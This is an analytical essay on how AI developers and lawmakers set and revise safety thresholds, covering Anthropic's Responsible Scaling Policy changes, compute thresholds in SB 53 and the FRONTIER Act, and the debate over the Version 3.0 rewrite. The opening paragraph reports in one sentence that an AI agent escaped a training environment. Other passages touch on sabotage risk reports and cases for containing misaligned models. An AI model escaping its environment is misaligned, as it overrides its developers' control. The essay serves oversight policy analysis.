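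That criticism is too harsh on the principle but fair to the proposal as it stands. A limit that loosens when "confidence" grows restrains a developer only if someone other than the developer has to be confident. OpenAI does have a real argument for applying the limits to all developers. Constantin reports that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had escaped from a training environment, and that the company says this pause came "at a real competitive cost". A shared limit would hold back its rivals too. To work as a revision schedule, the proposal would still need a starting score, dates for reconsidering it, a common set of texts on which to measure it, and a judge whom the companies do not choose.

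## When does protecting a threshold preserve a mistake?

Notice periods, outside approval, ratchets and schedules all make the existing text harder to change, so if it began as a poor guess, they keep the mistake in force for longer. Early guesses were likely to be poor because developers were writing about models that did not exist yet. Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat interfaces. Thirteen months later it dropped or replaced three of that policy's rules.

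### Three early rules that Anthropic gave up

In October 2024, Anthropic changed its threshold for autonomous replication, or self-copying, into a checkpoint. The company explains in its changelog that the threshold had been a stopgap while it worked out what the threats were. If Anthropic was right that the ability did not call for ASL-3 protections, keeping the threshold would have required expensive safeguards for models that did not need them.

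The tests for this threshold were also placeholders, consisting of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had already replaced them with tasks it considered better evidence, although on one reading, the policy required a formal revision first.

The sixfold buffer failed because nobody could measure it. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the threshold. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that margin, and its methods could not have produced a confident figure anyway. It relied on rough predictions instead. The company thought this posed little risk while abilities rose smoothly with scale, but warned that it might later need numerical predictions. The sixfold figure was a poor guess, but the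 reason for having a margin remained.

Anthropic's three-month testing schedule left too little time to test well. The team that overran the limit by three days used the extra time to improve its elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Some of Anthropic's tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but a strict deadline could still have made the company more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

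Anthropic was judging its own rules, and each change made its work easier. Even so, its account supports easy revision in at least two of the cases, because a company learns little about danger from a margin it cannot measure, and hurried tests are worse evidence than careful ones. The argument for dropping the self-copying threshold depends more on trusting the company's judgement about the threat.

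### A legal threshold that was too loose

Some early guesses were wrong in the other direction. California's SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU also counts all computation used for training, but its threshold is 10^25.

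The higher figure now misses many leading models. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The forum user backslashN (2026) cites a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* that these figures include reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training. Anthropic therefore seems to count operations in much the same way as California.

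"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN suggests that Anthropic's largest models, sold as Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California law, so the company would still have to publish a framework. But California would not require it to publish reports on new models below that threshold.

An early sign of this problem came ten months before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, which may have made the threshold look safe.

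The same amount of computing power also produces more capable models as training methods improve. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in the earlier illustration. Matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would restore its original coverage for only about two years.

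Anthropic has recommended that lower line since June 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, not only the size of one training run.

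The investor David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic's draft bill also used, would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He is probably right that more companies would cross it as computing gets cheaper. That is a flaw if the law is meant to cover only the leading companies, because a fixed threshold will catch too many others. But if the law is meant to cover dangerous models, it should apply to a start-up that can build one in 2028 as much as to a large company that can build one in 2026.

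Lowering the compute line would be a tightening, so a procedure that hinders only loosening would not preserve the mistake of setting the line too high. A rule that made every change equally hard would preserve it, as would the July FRONTIER text, under which only Congress could lower the line.

### What Anthropic replaced in February 2026

Anthropic's largest revision, Version 3.0, made repairs like these but also made a different kind of change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, subject to the marginal-risk clause in a footnote. The table shows the main changes.

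| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause or delay, unless the footnote applies | Publish an assessment of the risks and benefits, and delay only in certain cases that depend on rivals |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still promised, whatever rivals do |
| Protection of model weights from state-level attackers | Required of Anthropic at later thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry |
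| Thresholds for automated research | One for doing an entry-level researcher's work, another for dramatically faster progress | Only the one for dramatically faster progress |
| A case that the company has contained the risk from misaligned models | Required at the entry-level threshold | Recommended to the industry at the remaining threshold |
| Plans for better safeguards | Standards for two levels beyond current models, never fully defined | A public Roadmap of goals that are not hard commitments |

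GovAI points out that the rewrite also reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, Anthropic therefore keeps the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones it would have kept under the old policy.

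On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold. It had still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, so less was lost than the timing suggests. But the duty to make a full case at that threshold never came into effect.

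### Would one company's pause lower the total risk?

Anthropic justified the rewrite mainly by arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

Whether a pause then raises or lowers total risk depends on how much the other developers change. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 unit of risk and two careless ones add 3 each, for a total of 7. If the careful developer pauses, the other two still add 6. If they become 10% more dangerous without its research and example, the total falls to 6.6, but if they become 25% more dangerous, it rises to 7.5. The break-even point is about 17%. The pause would lower the total further if the others also slowed down because they no longer had a leader to chase.

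Nobody has measured this effect. Anthropic wrote that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its argument shows that an unconditional promise to pause could do harm, but not that it usually would.

Later events weaken one part of the argument. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Two months later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation required a higher standard than the company then met.

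This is close to what Anthropic's old policy had promised, and it came nine months after the company dropped that promise. OpenAI also held back its largest training run that autumn. Leading companies can therefore slow down on their own, at least for some weeks. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and a six-week delay does not show whether companies could sustain one that might last years. The decision also followed no standard that outsiders could have known in advance, so they could not have predicted the delay and cannot check whether the company has done enough to end it.

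### The dispute over the rewrite

Karnofsky defends the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as fixing a design flaw. He wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He cares about that pain because he expects staff who think a rule is unreasonable to follow its letter instead of its spirit, not because he values profit for its own sake. Burdensome rules that achieve little may also turn people against safety work in general.

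Karnofsky thinks a useful goal is ambitious but achievable. A runner, he says, will finish faster by trying to beat a personal record than by trying to beat the world record. Resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be that kind of goal, but protection against state-backed attackers did not. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection by then without pausing, possibly for years, or limiting the company's work so much that it amounted to a pause.

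Karnofsky also describes how a fixed goal can misdirect work. Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights. The company put much of its effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes large files such as the weights harder to steal. He considers that a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected duller measures that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

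Anthropic could have kept the old promise until the last moment and then used its escape clause. Karnofsky thinks this would have been worse, because staff would have worked under two incompatible plans and rivals would have learned that a company can scrap its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient.

GovAI began with a rather negative view and became more positive. It compares three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. The third option, which GovAI prefers, was to drop the promise openly and offer other measures. GovAI values the regular Risk Reports, especially because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

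They still have reservations about the change, which they think makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A report saying that the risk is too high but deployment is justified anyway would not cause as much alarm as a pause. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Those promises do not depend on what rivals do, so the argument about rivals is no reason to leave them out.

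The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that openly abandoning the promise was better than quietly breaking it later, and he does not think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. He objects that people relied on the promise, and that a company must face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is right. Only public anger enforced these commitments, and in his view Karnofsky treats that anger as a further reason to make fewer of them. Mowshowitz would now describe the contents of the policy as intentions.

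He also argues that Anthropic understated the size of the change. The old footnote covered an emergency in which a rival had gone ahead and Anthropic's own models would add little to the danger. The new policy lets Anthropic reach most thresholds first, even if doing so adds a great deal to the danger. The exception is its promise to delay highly capable models while it has a clear lead.

None of the three thinks the company would or should have kept the old promise regardless of the consequences. They disagree about what the company owed people who had believed the promise. A procedure for loosening thresholds can accommodate both sides if it lets a company correct a bad commitment but requires it to explain publicly who relied on that commitment and what they lose.

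### Which reasons should pass easily?

Arguments for loosening a threshold fall into three groups, and Version 3.0 drew on more than one. A procedure should treat the groups differently because their consequences for safety differ.

If the developer is right that a threshold misdescribed the danger, loosening it doesn't reduce safety, so the change should pass quickly. The self-copying threshold is the clearest example, if Anthropic judged the threat correctly. The developer should have to name the danger the threshold was meant to catch, give evidence that models can cross the threshold without posing that danger, and say which rule now covers models that do pose it.

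Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is not evidence that a model beyond it would be safe. Anthropic reports that the grey zone in biology, where tests established neither low nor high risk, lasted partly because laboratory studies were slow and more powerful models appeared before they ended. This shows that the threshold is hard to apply.

If a developer cannot build a required safeguard, the danger remains the same. The developer should be able to switch easily to another measure that gives the same protection. If there is none, the conditional promise central to these frameworks requires the developer to wait. Going ahead anyway means accepting more risk, so that decision needs the strictest review.

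The claim that a safeguard is impossible also needs checking. Anthropic moved a security standard that corresponds roughly to RAND's fourth level into its recommendations for the industry. To show how difficult the higher levels might be, it cited RAND's statement that the fifth level is "currently not possible", but this does not show that the safeguard Anthropic gave up was out of reach. Karnofsky makes the narrower and more relevant claim that the company could not build that safeguard in two years while developing models at its usual speed.

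Some people had already foreseen the difficulty. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of Anthropic, writes that he had repeatedly told people the company could not withstand state-backed hackers and would change the standard before having to meet it. Karnofsky had thought much the same about short timelines when he helped design the first policies, but he supported the goal anyway, hoping that companies would object to what they could not do or that someone would "figure something out". An exception for new evidence, like the one for water permits, would therefore probably not have covered this change.

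Rivals' failure to follow a developer's lead has no bearing on whether a threshold is in the right place, so it is not a reason to rewrite the threshold. The developer can instead report that its model has crossed the threshold, state that the recommended safeguards are missing, and ask for permission to proceed. Anthropic already has a rule that works roughly like this, which requires the board and the trust to approve a decision based largely on the risk from rivals.

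Reasons based on the behaviour of rivals or governments can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation. By December members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, though none has passed. A loosening that rests on such reasons should therefore have an end date, while a correction of a faulty threshold can be permanent.

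A developer will be tempted to claim whichever reason for a change is easiest to get approved. Splitting a large revision into parts, each with its own reason, would at least make that claim testable. In Version 3.0, the trust could have considered the new wording for automated research separately from the end of the promise to pause.

### Do rigid rules lead to weak promises?

A company has a reason to promise less if it expects to regret a strict promise and knows that the promise will be hard to change. Karnofsky, who helped to design such policies, has said that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy, which is direct evidence of this incentive. However, his remark is hypothetical, and he made it while defending a loosening.

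In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Version 3.0's threshold for requiring outside review of Risk Reports would ideally have been somewhat lower. He partly blames a shortage of time, but he was also comfortable with a commitment that took effect late because Anthropic was less likely to regret it if no suitable reviewer was available. He likewise kept the promises about competitors few and general because Anthropic can rarely be sure what its rivals are doing.

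Anthropic also considered keeping the old structure and defining the missing safeguards for ASL-4 and above so that compliance was easy, but says this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. A rule against loosening the existing text would not have prevented this, because a company can add a weak standard where none existed without loosening anything already written. This workaround becomes more attractive as a procedure makes it harder to revise the policy openly.

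The evidence is limited because it comes almost entirely from one company and one author. Other developers wrote vague frameworks even though they could revise them at any time, and the median score in Stelling and colleagues' assessment was 18%. Rigid rules therefore cannot be the main cause of weak commitments so far. They could still make the problem worse, particularly if critics attack companies that break specific promises and ignore those that never made any.

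### Ways to make a wrong threshold less costly

A developer may be more willing to set a strict threshold if it can correct a mistake soon. Suppose a wrongly loose threshold does 10 units of harm before anyone tightens it, and a needlessly strict one does 1 unit a year. If correcting a needlessly strict threshold takes five years, the earlier decision rule favours strictness only when the chance that it is needed exceeds 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. If a review corrects the threshold after one year, the required chance falls to 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09. A developer that puts the chance at 0.2 would therefore adopt the strict threshold only with the one-year review.

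Three designs could shorten the life of a mistake without making every loosening easy.

| Design | What it is best for | What stays protected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional threshold | A danger that nobody can yet measure well | The stated purpose | The developer may call everything provisional |
| Temporary waiver | A sound rule that does harm in one case | The full text | Repeated waivers can become the real rule |
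| Equivalent replacement | An outdated test or measure | The level of protection | Someone has to judge equivalence |

Version 3.0 already had a provisional threshold for automated research. It called its measure, the compression of two years of progress into one, a "working operationalization", so readers knew the measure might change, and it soon did. Anthropic also wrote that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

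The label left open who could change the measure, on what evidence and by when. The placeholder tasks in the first policy had a similar gap, since Anthropic was unsure afterwards whether it should have revised the policy before replacing them. A better version would protect the purpose as strictly as any other threshold and let the developer adjust the measure at a review on a fixed date. Until then, the provisional measure would apply in full, so the developer could not treat it as optional.

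A waiver excuses one departure from a rule without changing the rule. When better tests needed three more days, Anthropic could have covered the delay with a two-week waiver instead of doubling the interval. If the same team had needed a waiver every quarter, that would have been good evidence that the interval was wrong. A limit of, say, two waivers a year for any one rule would force the developer to propose a revision instead of relying on repeated waivers.

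A proper waiver would need prior approval, an end date and a substitute safeguard while it is in force. Anthropic's present practice is looser, because its promise to try to avoid significant increases in risk covers only lasting changes. A short departure could therefore be more dangerous than a lasting change, and the public might not hear of it until the next Risk Report, up to six months later.

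What a company must admit when it asks for a waiver also matters. In 2023 METR suggested an escape clause for developers whose rivals rushed ahead. As quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the clause required a developer to exhaust other remedies first and to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this assumed clearer evidence than a company may have, because it may stay in the grey zone for a long time. If a waiver requires an admission of immediate danger, a company in that position will say it does not need a waiver. It could more honestly say that it can no longer demonstrate safety, and that should be enough to trigger the review.

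Anthropic has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as robust when their details change, and equivalent replacement applies the same standard to thresholds. The developer could test the old and new versions of a threshold on the same past models and invented cases. The new version would have to cover every case that posed the danger in question, but it could exclude cases that the old one had covered by accident.

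A compute line of 10^25 would pass such a test at once because it catches every model above 10^26. The informal estimates that replaced the sixfold buffer would probably fail until Anthropic could show that they gave as much warning. Testing every six months might pass if the better tests found more dangerous abilities than the frequent ones had. The test must compare dangers, not just count models, because the replacement for the self-copying threshold would let through some models that the original stopped. That would be acceptable only if an outside reviewer agreed that those models were harmless.
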